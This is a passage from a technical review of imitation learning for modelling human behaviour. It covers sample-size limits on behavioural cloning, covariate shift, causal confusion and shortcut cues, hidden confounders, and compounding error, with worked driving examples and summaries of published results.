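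Estimating the ratio requires knowing which states will come up in use. If the model only predicts people, the modeller can record these states without recording what anyone did in them. Goel and colleagues give the example of public dashcam footage, which shows the situations drivers face in a new city but not their steering commands. If the model controls the car, its own actions affect ν, and its errors can build up by leading it into unfamiliar states.

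### Proven limits on imitation

Rajaraman and colleagues used the missing mass to study how well any method can imitate an expert from N demonstrations. Their setting is *tabular*: there are finitely many states, and the right action in one state gives no information about the right action in another. Each demonstration lasts H steps. At each step, the expert earns a reward between 0 and 1 that the learner never observes. The *shortfall* is the expert's expected total reward minus the learned policy's.

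They proved that if the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, the expected shortfall of behavioural cloning is at most about SH²/N. The cloned policy copies the expert in every recorded state, so it can make errors only in unrecorded ones. The total frequency of unrecorded states at any step is at most 4S/(9N) on average. The proof counts each of those states as an error and assumes that each error loses all the reward for the rest of the trajectory, which gives the factor H². With 100 states (S), 20 steps (H) and 10,000 demonstrations (N), the expected shortfall is at most 1.8 out of a possible 20.

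This bound holds however the cloned policy acts in unrecorded states, so it covers every deterministic policy that copies the expert in the recorded ones. These policies make up the lookup table's consistent set. For experts who choose at random, they analysed the simple solution that made the fitted driver brake half the time at distance 16. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives a more recent method for tabular problems that handles unrecorded states in the same way.

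Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Their worst case has many states, each with probability 1/(N + 1), the probability at which a state adds most to the expected missing mass. The expert's action leads to a random state, and any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. In a state the demonstrations don't include, the learner can only guess. The limit holds even if the learner can act in the environment for N episodes and ask the expert what to do, because a wrong action takes it to the dead end, where it can learn nothing more.

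The theory is too pessimistic about human behaviour in one way. We can usually infer something about what a driver would do at mark 10 from what she does at mark 9, but the theory rules this out. The formula's limit falls to zero as N grows, but like the Hellinger bound, it doesn't cover states that the policy never reaches, such as mark 16.

Later work changed the assumptions. The table gives upper bounds on the shortfall, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. M is the number of policies in the model class.

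| Setting | Expert | Limit on shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular, separate rule for each step | Always acts the same way | SH²/N |
| Tabular, separate rule for each step | Chooses at random | SH² ln N / N |
| Tabular, and the learner knows how actions change the state | Always acts the same way | SH^1.5/N |
| Any finite class that contains the expert | Always acts the same way | H ln M / N |
| Any finite class that contains the expert | Chooses at random | H √(ln M / N) |

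A learner that knows how actions change the state can plan its way back to familiar states after a mistake. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, showed that the factor H^1.5 in the third row is unavoidable once there are at least three states. They also found that assuming the expert acts optimally can help a learner with this knowledge. The assumption doesn't improve the worst case for a learner that doesn't know how actions change the state.

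The last two rows come from Foster and colleagues. The improvement from H² to H in the fourth row depends on the policy using the same rule at every step, so that ln M doesn't grow with H. Neural networks usually work this way. If each step has its own rule, ln M grows in proportion to H and the H² dependence returns. The dependence on the number of states, S, also returns if the class consists of lookup tables, because ln M is S ln 2 when there are two actions.

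A person's behaviour is much harder to learn when their choices depend on everything that has happened so far, because every history is effectively a separate state. Lazzati and Metelli construct a case with S states and H steps in which (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations are too few for any method to estimate the distribution of the person's total reward accurately. For 11 states and six steps, that is 99,999 demonstrations. Their method avoids this exponential growth by using a less demanding measure of accuracy and summarising the history as a rounded running total of reward.

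### When people choose at random

One observation reveals a person's policy in a state if she always does the same thing there, but it reveals very little if her choices vary. An estimate of a probability p from n independent choices has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the driver who brakes at distance 10 three times in ten, ten observations give a standard error of 0.145. It takes 84 observations to reduce it to 0.05 and 2,100 to reduce it to 0.01. Even the regular driver's record doesn't prove that she always brakes at mark 12. She braked there in all fifty approaches, but a driver who brakes there with probability 0.94 would do the same about 5 percent of the time.

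Rajaraman and colleagues show that, when there is only one state, the error in the estimated action probabilities shrinks in proportion to √(A/N) for an expert who chooses at random among A actions, compared with 1/N for one who always acts the same way. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the corresponding lower limits on how many demonstrations a learner needs, which double for a consistent expert and quadruple for a random one when the permitted shortfall is halved. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when the expert's choices are random and the feedback is noisy, the number of demonstrations must grow in proportion to the number of steps, even if the learner can query the expert during training.

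The second row of the table seems to conflict with this, because SH² ln N / N shrinks faster than 1/√N. But the two results appear to measure different things. Rajaraman and colleagues average the shortfall over all the datasets the expert might have produced, so a dataset that makes the policy brake slightly too often can cancel out one that makes it brake slightly too rarely. Foster and colleagues prove what can happen on a single dataset. A modeller of human behaviour has one dataset and wants the probabilities to be right, so the slower 1/√N rate is the better guide.

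Observing many people once each in a state gives different information from observing the same person there many times. If a modeller records thousands of drivers once each and finds that 30 percent brake at mark 10, every driver might brake there 30 percent of the time, or 30 percent of drivers might always brake there and the rest never. Recording more drivers once each can't distinguish these possibilities, however many are added, but recording each driver twice can. A driver's two choices would always agree if drivers have fixed habits, and would agree 58 percent of the time if each driver chooses at random. The difference matters when a planner has already observed a particular driver once, because that observation helps predict the driver's next choice only if habits are fixed.

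### Continuous states

If the state is an exact distance in metres, the missing mass is 100 percent after any number of draws, so the modeller has to rely on an assumption such as smoothness. Suppose the probability of braking changes by at most 0.1 per metre, and unlimited data show it to be 0 at the far edge of a 15-metre gap and 1 at the near edge. The probability must then be between 0.25 and 0.75 in the middle of the gap, and between 0 and 0.5 at a point five metres in from the far edge.

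Smoothness therefore gives some information about behaviour inside the gap, but more data from the edges won't narrow these ranges. Beyond the last recorded state, it is informative over a shorter distance because there are records on only one side. If the probability of braking is 1 at the last recorded distance, it must be at least 0.5 five metres further on, but ten metres further on it could be anything. The smoothness assumption can also be false. The regular driver never brakes at mark 11 and always brakes at mark 12, so the assumption fails for her unless the marks are at least ten metres apart. Records from both marks would show this failure, but they would not show a jump inside the gap.

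Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, derives how quickly a learner can estimate a smooth function when the states it meets in use are distributed differently from those in training. The rate depends on how often the states met in use fall where training data are sparse. The paper measures this by averaging the training density, raised to the power −γ, over the states that arise in use. The largest γ for which this average is finite indicates how well the data transfer. If this index is large enough, the squared error falls as fast as it would without any shift. For a function of one variable with bounded slope, a thousand times as much data then reduces the error about a hundredfold. If the index is only 1/3, the same increase reduces it about tenfold.

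In a true gap the training density is zero, so the average is infinite for every positive γ and the index is 0. The theory then gives no guarantee that more data will reduce the error, which agrees with the fixed ranges in the braking example. Having more inputs also slows improvement, even without a shift. With ten inputs instead of one, a thousand times as much data reduces the error only about threefold.

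A modeller who relies on smoothness also has to decide how strongly to impose it. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) studies a method that penalises rough functions. When the coverage ratio is bounded, a well-chosen penalty achieves the best possible error rate, but the best penalty gets weaker as the bound rises. Tuning the penalty on held-out data from the training range may therefore make the model too smooth elsewhere.

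Continuous actions cause a related problem, because two people almost never turn a steering wheel by exactly the same angle. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that a learner that minimises the number of mismatches or the log loss can't imitate even a perfectly consistent expert when actions are continuous. The paper studies policies that divide the range of actions into a finite number of bins.

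### More people or more kinds of situation

Advice about collecting demonstrations can confuse having too few demonstrations with having too narrow a range of situations. Wang (2025), in *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning*, observes that robots usually work in a much broader range of situations than their datasets contain, and recommends collecting more varied states and more varied actions in the same state. But the supporting theorems assume that the dataset is a random sample from the situations in use. Their bounds shrink as the sample grows, so they cover a shortage of data but not situations that the collection process excludes. The advice about actions also suits robots better than models of human behaviour. A robot's trainer can ask for more varied demonstrations, but a human model is supposed to learn how much a person's choices vary.

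A modeller can find out which problem is more pressing by adding data in two ways. Suppose a city has 50 crossings with 100 states at each, all equally common when the model is used, and every driver does the same thing in the same state. The modeller fits a lookup table to records drawn at random, either from five of the crossings or from all 50. The table below shows the expected share of situations that would arise in use but for which the model has no record.

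| Records | From 5 crossings | From all 50 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| 5,000 | 90.0% | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 90.0% | 0.005% |

The choice of crossings hardly matters with 500 records, because both datasets are far too small, but it matters a great deal with 5,000. A modeller who compared the two strategies only at the smallest size might conclude that breadth isn't worth the effort, so it is better to compare them at several sizes.

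With real people, the modeller sets aside some kinds of situation entirely as a fixed test set, then fits the model three times: on the original data, on the original data plus more people or repetitions in the same kinds of situation, and on the original data plus an equal number of records from new kinds. Psych-101 has enough people and experiments for this comparison. If extra people improve predictions in the familiar situations but not in the test set, while new kinds of situation improve both, the original range was too narrow. If extra people also improve predictions in the test set, at least part of the problem was a shortage of data. It is also worth training each version several times with different random seeds. If the runs' predictions on the test set differ less after new data is added, that is evidence that the data ruled out some of the rival policies.

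The test loss can also stop falling for reasons unrelated to coverage. It may have reached the entropy of people's choices, which the modeller can estimate if the test set includes many choices in the same state. Or the model class may contain no better policy, in which case a larger class should do better on the same data. The new kinds of situation shouldn't be near-copies of those in the test set, because adding a crossing two streets away from a test crossing may improve the model's score considerably without improving its predictions of drivers on a motorway.

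## Policies that copy the right actions from the wrong cues

A dataset can cover the full range of every input and still miss most combinations of inputs. Suppose the records from the 50 crossings include thousands of approaches on wet roads and on dry ones, by day and by night, but it rained every night and never by day. The records then contain only two of the four possible combinations of weather and daylight. If drivers braked earlier on the wet nights, the reason could be the rain, the dark or the two together. Policies based on these three explanations fit the records equally well but disagree about when to brake on a wet afternoon. With ten two-valued inputs that always change together, the records would contain only two of 1,024 possible combinations, and summarising each input separately would not reveal the gap.

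Usually there are a few exceptions, such as a shower one afternoon, so unlimited data would in principle settle the question. But a policy that gets every exception wrong has only a slightly higher training loss, so it can easily pass as a good fit. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts actions in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and a camera films both the dashboard and the road. Suppose that in 300 frames of film the driver stops once, braking for 30 frames because of a pedestrian, and that the light lags one frame behind the brake.

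The rule "brake if the brake light was already on" is wrong on the frame where she starts to brake, because the light is still off, and on the frame after she releases the brake, because the light is still on. That is 2 errors in 300 frames, or 0.67 percent. But a car that follows the rule never begins to brake, because its light is off at the start and only braking would turn it on.

A policy that outputs probabilities does no better. If its only input is the light, its best fit is to brake with probability 29/30 when the light is on and 1/270 when it is off. That gives a loss of 0.037 nats per frame, compared with 0.325 for a policy that ignores every input and brakes 10 percent of the time. In use, this policy would brake on 10 percent of frames in the long run, in stops that last 30 frames on average, as the driver does. But its stops would be unrelated to pedestrians. If a pedestrian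 waited at the kerb for 30 frames, the car would have about an 11 percent chance of starting to brake in that time.

Whether the light policy counts as a good fit depends on the tolerance, ε. A rule based on the pedestrian fits every frame, so L* is zero, and the light policy is in the consistent set if ε is 0.04 nats but not if it is 0.03. Over 300 frames, the difference in fit shifts the odds towards the pedestrian rule by a factor of about 59,000, but a modeller who is satisfied with 99 percent accuracy ignores this evidence.

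The wrong rule can also fit the demonstrations better than the right one. Pedestrians are harder to detect than dashboard lights, and a network that misjudges the pedestrian on 1 percent of frames makes 3 errors, one more than the light rule.

Filming more stops of the same kind leaves the light rule's error rate at 0.67 percent. A faster camera makes the rule's errors harder to detect. At ten times the frame rate, the same stop fills 300 frames out of 3,000 and the rule is still wrong on two, so its error rate falls to 0.067 percent. If the camera is so slow that the light comes on in the same frame as the brake, the rule fits perfectly and no error tolerance can exclude it. A better check is to compute a separate error rate for the frames where the driver's action changes, since the light rule gets both of them wrong.

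### Learners that see the previous action

De Haan and colleagues call this failure *causal misidentification*. In their illustration, a network whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on. An identical network with the dashboard covered learns to respond to the road and drives well. Both networks could have learned any policy that ignores the dashboard, but the extra information made the first one worse by adding other policies that also fit the demonstrations.

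They tested the idea on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Programs trained by trial and error, not people, supplied the demonstrations. For each task, networks with the same architecture learned from the same demonstrations under two conditions. In one, the network also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in the state or as a digit in the corner of the game screen. In the other, it received random noise in place of the extra number, or the screen without the digit.

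Networks trained with and without the previous action as an input both reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. When they took control, the networks without this input approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while the others needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the networks given the previous action had lower held-out loss but earned less reward.

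De Haan and colleagues reproduce evidence from a more realistic setting that Dequan Wang and others published in 2019. Wang's group trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from an overhead view, with and without the car's past positions.

| Inputs | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
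| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove only a little over half as far. (Perplexity over a set of discrete actions can't be below 1, so these figures may be the underlying loss.) De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal misidentification. It fits the pattern they predict, but I would put it less strongly, because nobody checked what the policy was responding to. It may have copied its own past movements, or it may have encountered histories unlike any in its training data.

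Watching the expert for longer would not have revealed which inputs it used. In MountainCar, the expert acts on the car's position and velocity, which share 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with its action. The previous action, which the expert ignores, shares 0.654 bits, more than position does, so correlation can't separate the causes from the other inputs. A standard statistical test checks whether an input still shares information with the action once the previous state and action are known. The three figures then fall to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so none of the inputs appears to matter. Position and velocity follow exactly from the previous state and action, so they add no new information, even though the expert relies on them. An experimenter could settle the question by switching the brake light on by hand and seeing whether the driver brakes.

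### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues propose a set of experiments of this kind as a remedy. With n inputs, the expert could be using any of 2ⁿ subsets. They train a single network on all of these subsets by hiding a random selection of inputs at each training step and giving the network an extra input that marks which ones are hidden, which produces a policy for every subset. The learner must then find the right subset, either by acting in the environment or by querying the expert.

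If the learner acts, it runs one of the policies for an episode and uses linear regression on the total reward to estimate how much each input helps. It then favours the selections of inputs that look best by these estimates. If the learner asks, it collects states by running a mixture of the policies and asks the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most. It then chooses the selection that best predicts the expert's answers. It measures disagreement by an average KL divergence, whereas d(s) takes the largest gap.

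Acting worked well on MountainCar and Hopper. After tens of episodes, the learner found the correct inputs and earned nearly as much reward as networks that had never seen the previous action. GAIL, a method that trains a policy by trial and error until its trajectories resemble the expert's, did as well on Hopper but took about 1,500 episodes. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which itself lowered the reward somewhat. Their method matched networks that used the same compression and saw no digit in Pong and UpNDown, and closed part of the gap with them in Enduro.

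Asking the expert closed part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper with few queries, while DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert about the states the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Asking the expert didn't help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

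The search also needs inputs with separate meanings. When a random rotation mixed MountainCar's three inputs, so that each number combined all three, the score after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165 (closer to zero is better).

For modelling human behaviour, asking people questions seems better than a search guided by reward, despite its weaker results. The search favours inputs that lead to good performance, and people don't always use those. If a driver brakes late because she watches the car ahead instead of the kerb, the search would correct her mistake, and the model would predict her behaviour less well. A model based on her answers would keep the mistake, which is one reason to want good general methods for querying people.

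*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the search by acting to a newer policy on a simulated two-armed robot. The robot had to pick up a red cube and pass it from one arm to the other. During training, six irrelevant cubes lay on the table, always in the same places. The ordinary policy succeeded 89 percent of the time with those cubes present but only 23 percent without them. The search raised the success rate without them to 82 percent. A random selection of inputs reached 48 percent, so a fair part of the gain came from training with hidden inputs rather than from finding the right ones. Training the ordinary policy on scenes with one to six cubes in varied places raised success to 91 percent, but it needed new demonstrations.

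It is less clear that the original failure was causal confusion. The cubes never moved, so the policy couldn't have used them to predict which way the arm should go. It may have failed only because a table without cubes looked unlike anything in its training data, which would be an ordinary gap in the support. The search may help with both causal confusion and gaps in the support.

### Shortcuts in pooled robot data

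Pooling data from many sources broadens it but can also create shortcuts. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory tends to use its own room, cameras and tasks, and only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks appear in more than one sub-dataset. The background of an image is therefore a strong clue to the task, and a policy may learn to use the background and ignore its instructions. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, but all three picked up a Coke can, which is a task from a different sub-dataset.

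They explain this with a simple model. Let u be what should determine the action, such as the instruction, and v something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. They measure how closely the two go together by

Ī = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

where I is the information that u and v share and H is entropy, both in bits. Ī is 0 if u and v are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose the dataset pools two sub-datasets of equal size, u and v are independent within each, and the two have no tasks or viewpoints in common. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset a record came from and nothing more, so I is exactly 1 bit. Working out the entropies gives

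Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so a policy can ignore the instruction and lose nothing. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and Ī falls to 1/3.

In the second case, the viewpoint still carries 1 bit of information about the task, and half of the 64 pairings of task and viewpoint are still missing. But the viewpoint only narrows the task down to four possibilities, so the policy has to use the instruction to fit the data. This makes the policy less likely to learn the shortcut, but doesn't rule it out.

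Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound on Ī that falls to zero when the sub-datasets share all their tasks and viewpoints. The proof assumes that shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets, and the bound can fail without this condition. Suppose two laboratories both use a left and a right camera and both record two tasks. One uses the left camera 99 percent of the time and, independently, records task A 99 percent of the time. The other does the reverse. Because they share both cameras and both tasks, the bound is 0, but the true value of Ī is 0.86. A few shared examples don't break the link between camera and task if nearly all the data still follow it.

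Controlled experiments by Xing and colleagues support this idea. In simulation, a robot arm had to put a bowl on a plate in ten tasks, each with a different starting position for the bowl and a matching instruction. They trained three kinds of policy, including π0, which was pretrained on large robot datasets. The training data had two sub-datasets, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own bowl positions, and the tests swapped these pairings. Widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, took all three policies from no successes to some. More bowl positions also helped, except for the one policy that received no instructions.

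More variety can also do harm. Raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten, so that each of the ten tasks had its own, cut one policy's success rate on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint to zero. The data went from containing 10 of 20 possible pairings to 10 of 100, and the viewpoint alone now identified the task.

The last test used a real robot arm and π0. Xing and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations with one object from the left camera and 20 with another object from the right, then swapped the cameras. People watched a video of each trial and scored it 1 if the robot clearly followed the camera instead of the instruction, 0.5 if they couldn't tell, and 0 otherwise.

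| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus artificial images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

With ten trials per condition, each rate is probably based on about 20 trials. The improvement from 0.2 to 0.75 is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between 0.55 and 0.75 could be chance.

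The result with the third object is the most interesting, because the data still had no swapped pairings for the first two objects. A lookup table could still have followed the camera for those two. π0 didn't, presumably because one rule based on the instruction is simpler than a separate rule for each object. The result therefore depended on both the new data and the network's inductive bias, and a different network might need more data.

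Xing and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts policies learn from the full collection. Shortcuts are also hard to identify in models of people. Researchers dispute, for example, whether Centaur, a language model trained on Psych-101, relies on them.

### Causes that the records leave out

Unlike in the cases so far, the true cause of an action is often missing from the data. For example, a driver may respond to a pedestrian's expression, which the camera is too far away to record. A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded factor that affects both the person's action and something else of interest, such as how well the action turns out.

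Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, show how bad this can be. In their setting, the expert sees a context that the demonstrations omit, and the learner will see the context in use. Their proof starts from a case with one state, two contexts and two actions, which translates easily to the crossing. Let the context be whether the pedestrian is watching the car, and suppose the records say only that the driver braked in 70 percent of approaches. Two quite different drivers could have produced them:

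- A cautious driver brakes when the pedestrian is not watching, at a crossing where 70 percent of pedestrians are not.
- A taxi driver looking for passengers brakes when the pedestrian is watching, at a crossing where 70 percent of them are.

The two drivers' records are identical, and more data of this kind won't tell the drivers apart. A learner that picks the wrong driver will be wrong about every approach. It will also do as badly as possible by the right driver's standards, since each policy is best for its own driver's goals and scores zero by the other's. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this catastrophic imitation. They prove that such a pair of policies exists whenever there are at least as many contexts as actions, the context doesn't affect which state comes next, and nobody knows how common each context was in the demonstrations.

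Relaxing these conditions can help. If the modeller knows that 70 percent of the recorded pedestrians were not watching, then among drivers who always respond the same way to a given context, only the cautious one fits. Knowing the split doesn't help if it was 50–50, because both drivers would brake half the time. Later events may also reveal the context, for instance if pedestrians who aren't watching tend to walk out.

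A policy can also go wrong when it relies on a noisy measurement of a hidden cause, because the measurement's accuracy can change. Suppose drivers slow down early if and only if they feel that the road is slippery, which happens half the time, and the car has a sensor that is right about this 90 percent of the time. A cloned policy learns that a "slippery" reading means a 90 percent chance of slowing early. In a car whose sensor is right only 60 percent of the time, the policy still predicts 90 percent when the correct figure is 60. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, show that this kind of bias remains however many demonstrations there are. Leaving the measurement out doesn't reliably fix the bias, because the recorded state may also be correlated with the hidden cause, and that correlation can change too.

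They propose instead to target the action the expert would take most often if someone set the visible state and let the hidden cause vary as it does in the population. This target doesn't depend on how the sensor works. The learner can recover it from demonstrations under certain conditions, one of which is that the previous visible state and the measurement are independent given the hidden cause. The drawback is that the policy ignores the hidden cause. If 60 percent of drivers would brake in some state, the target is to brake, which is little use for predicting what the other 40 percent would do.

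### Matching results without knowing the reasons

A learner may be able to match an expert's performance without knowing why the expert acted. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, work out when this is possible. They call the expert's performance *imitable* if the learner can compute, from the recorded data alone, a policy that gives the same distribution of rewards as the expert's, whatever the unseen details of the situation.

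Suppose a commuter takes whichever road a radio presenter recommends, which is the north road on 70 percent of days and the south road on the rest. The presenter picks at random, so the recommendation is unrelated to the traffic. A learner without access to the radio can take the north road on a random 70 percent of days and get the same distribution of journey times. But it doesn't capture how the commuter decides, and it can't predict which road she will take tomorrow.

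Now suppose the presenter knows about the traffic. The learner can copy the 70 percent exactly and still have longer journeys, because it takes the north road on the wrong days. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example in which a drone films cars on a motorway but can't see the tail light of the car in front. The right action depends on both the recorded positions and the light. The expert always chooses correctly and earns an average reward of 1. A learner that reproduces the expert's frequency of each action earns 0.5, because without the light it chooses at random with equal odds.

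Their main theorem gives the exact condition, assuming the modeller knows which variables affect which. The learner must have a set of inputs that, once known, leave nothing hidden linking the expert's choice of action to the reward except through the action itself. If such a set exists, the learner should copy how often the expert takes each action given those inputs. Ordinary cloning meets the condition if the learner sees everything the expert responds to. Without such a set, no method can guarantee a match from knowledge of the causal structure alone. Tennenholtz and colleagues similarly prove that, in their setting, any policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies of states and actions is optimal if the reward doesn't depend on the hidden context and every context met in use also occurred in the demonstrations.

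A learner may imitate an expert better with fewer inputs. In a simulated motorway test, Zhang and colleagues gave one learner only the speed of the car in front, and another that speed plus whether a car to the left was braking. The total difference between the learner's and the expert's reward distributions was 0.0018 with the single input and 0.2937 with both. The left-hand car responds to the weather, which also affects the reward, and to a tail light that the expert can see but the learner can't. If that car brakes when the tail light is off, bad weather is the likely reason. Among moments when it is braking, the expert's response to the tail light is therefore correlated with the weather, and a learner that can't see the light fails to reproduce that correlation.

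Even when the condition fails, a policy may still match the expert's performance, depending on the numbers in the data. In one of their examples, an expert takes action 0 in 82 percent of cases and action 1 in the rest, depending on a hidden variable, and achieves a good outcome 82 percent of the time. A policy that always takes action 0 achieves a good outcome just as often, but it mispredicts the expert every time she takes action 1.

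## What happens when a learned policy meets new states

A learned policy's actions affect which states it reaches next, so one error can take it to a state that isn't in the demonstrations, with no example of how to get back. Further errors may follow, a process engineers call *compounding error*.

### How one error in a thousand can cost five steps

Suppose a car can be in one of two states, in its lane or on the verge. At each step, a policy steers for one of them, and the car ends the step there. Each demonstration is a 100-step drive in which the driver keeps the car in its lane, so the verge never appears in the records. A step counts as lost if the car ends it on the verge.

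A cloned policy makes an error with probability 0.001 whenever the car is in the lane. Its average loss on the demonstrations is 0.001 nats, so it belongs to the consistent set at any tolerance above that.

If the policy never steers back from the verge, an error at step t costs that step and all the later ones. The car is still in the lane after t steps with probability 0.999ᵗ, so the expected number of lost steps is

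Σₜ (1 − 0.999ᵗ) ≈ 0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 5.

Suppose a learned driving policy has a 0.001 chance of error at each step of a 100-step drive, and each step off course adds 1 to the loss. If the policy never recovers from an error, its expected loss is 4.9. If it always steers back at once, each error affects only one step, and the expected loss is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. With error rate ε and T steps, the two losses are roughly εT²/2 and εT. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises them to 18.8 and 0.2.

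Other policies fall between these extremes and steer back with some probability at each step on the verge. If that probability is one half, as in a lookup table that gives equal probability to all actions in unvisited states, the expected loss is about 0.2 steps. If it is one in ten, the expected loss is about 0.9 steps. All these policies have the same training and held-out error. The coverage ratio is infinite because the verge occurs in use but never in training. More drives of the same kind might reduce the error rate, but the worst of these policies would still lose about fifty times as many steps as the best.

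Foster and colleagues credit Ross and Bagnell with a 2010 proof that growth with the square of the length can occur, even in a problem with three states. They define *recoverability* as the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the lane-and-verge example, that is one step's reward, assuming the driver would steer back. The cloned policy can still lose the reward for nearly the whole drive, because it stays in control after its error and may not have learned what she would do there. A learner could get that information by having her label the states it reaches.

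Steering back is the best action for a robot, but a model of a person shouldn't necessarily predict it. A drowsy driver might stay on the verge for some time, and drives when she stayed awake wouldn't show this.

### When longer tasks are no harder

The classical analysis of cloning first bounds the error rate per step on the expert's states. With n demonstrations and M candidate policies, this rate is at most about ln M / n. The analysis then multiplies the rate by the number of steps, H, to bound the chance of an error anywhere in the trajectory. Multiplying again by R, the most reward that can be lost through an error, bounds the expected loss of reward. If the reward per step is at most 1, R equals H and the bound grows with H².

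In 2024, Foster and colleagues removed one factor of H by comparing whole trajectories. Let ρ be the probability that the learned policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a trajectory. The reward matches the expert's if there is no disagreement and falls short by at most R if there is one, so the expected shortfall is at most Rρ. Both policies pass through the same states until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever policy is acting. The analysis can therefore move from the expert's states to the learner's without weakening the bound. The learner's actions after the first disagreement don't affect the bound, which already counts all the reward as lost.

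Cloning with the logarithmic loss maximises the likelihood of whole trajectories, which keeps ρ small. With probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ 8R ln(2M/δ) / n.

For the 21 threshold policies, 10,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, this limits the chance of any disagreement in a trajectory to 0.54 percent, whether the trajectory has 100 steps or 1,000. A fixed error rate of 0.001 per step would give a 9.5 percent chance of at least one error in 100 steps and 63 percent in 1,000.

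The result depends on several assumptions:

- The expert always takes the same action in a given state.
- The model class contains the expert's policy and uses the same rule at every step.
- The total reward stays within a fixed range R however long the task is.

People often don't meet the first condition. When the expert's choices are random and each step is worth up to 1, the number of trajectories needed can grow with H², even if there are only two candidate policies and the learner can query the expert. The number grows in proportion to H if no single action can change the expected future reward by more than a fixed amount.

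Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, rescaling rewards so that the total did not grow with task length. The shortfall hardly changed with length in either task. It did grow with length in a task where the learner had to close brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings require a more complex policy. Each imitator had the same network architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy.

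A model of human behaviour has no such assurance. If the best policy in the class still makes an error once in 1,000 steps, the extra factor of H can return, and more data won't remove it. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can't recognise hand gestures at junctions. Such a learner can't avoid every mistake, so it should avoid those it can't recover from. The demonstrations don't show which mistakes these are, so the learner needs practice in the environment or knowledge of how its actions change the state.

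Practice that starts only from the expert's states may not help. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but still be unable to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore suggest also starting from states that the learner can reach. A modeller might take these states from less expert demonstrations.

### When something outside the policy changes

Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover states that neither policy reaches, but those states can matter if the environment changes. For example, two cloned policies may both have learned never to leave the lane, but if the car ended up on the verge, one would steer back and the other would stay there.

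In a windy season, a gust has a 0.001 chance of pushing the car onto the verge at each step. The policy that steers back loses 0.1 steps in 100 and the one that stays there loses 4.9, the same as before. The cause is now the wind instead of the policy's own errors, so even perfect imitation in still air doesn't prevent these losses.

Foster and colleagues construct a related case in which one state would reveal which of two candidate policies the expert follows, but the expert never visits it. A learner can't identify the policy from any number of demonstrations, but it can do so almost immediately if it deliberately visits that state and queries the expert there.

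### Two experts with identical demonstrations

When actions are continuous, like steering angles, nearly every trajectory contains a slight disagreement, so a bound based on ρ is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small errors can grow exponentially even when disturbances to the car die away quickly both with nobody steering and with the expert in control.

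Their proof centres on two possible worlds, each with its own expert. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and an action adds u to x and v to y. With one choice of their parameter, the worlds are as follows.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
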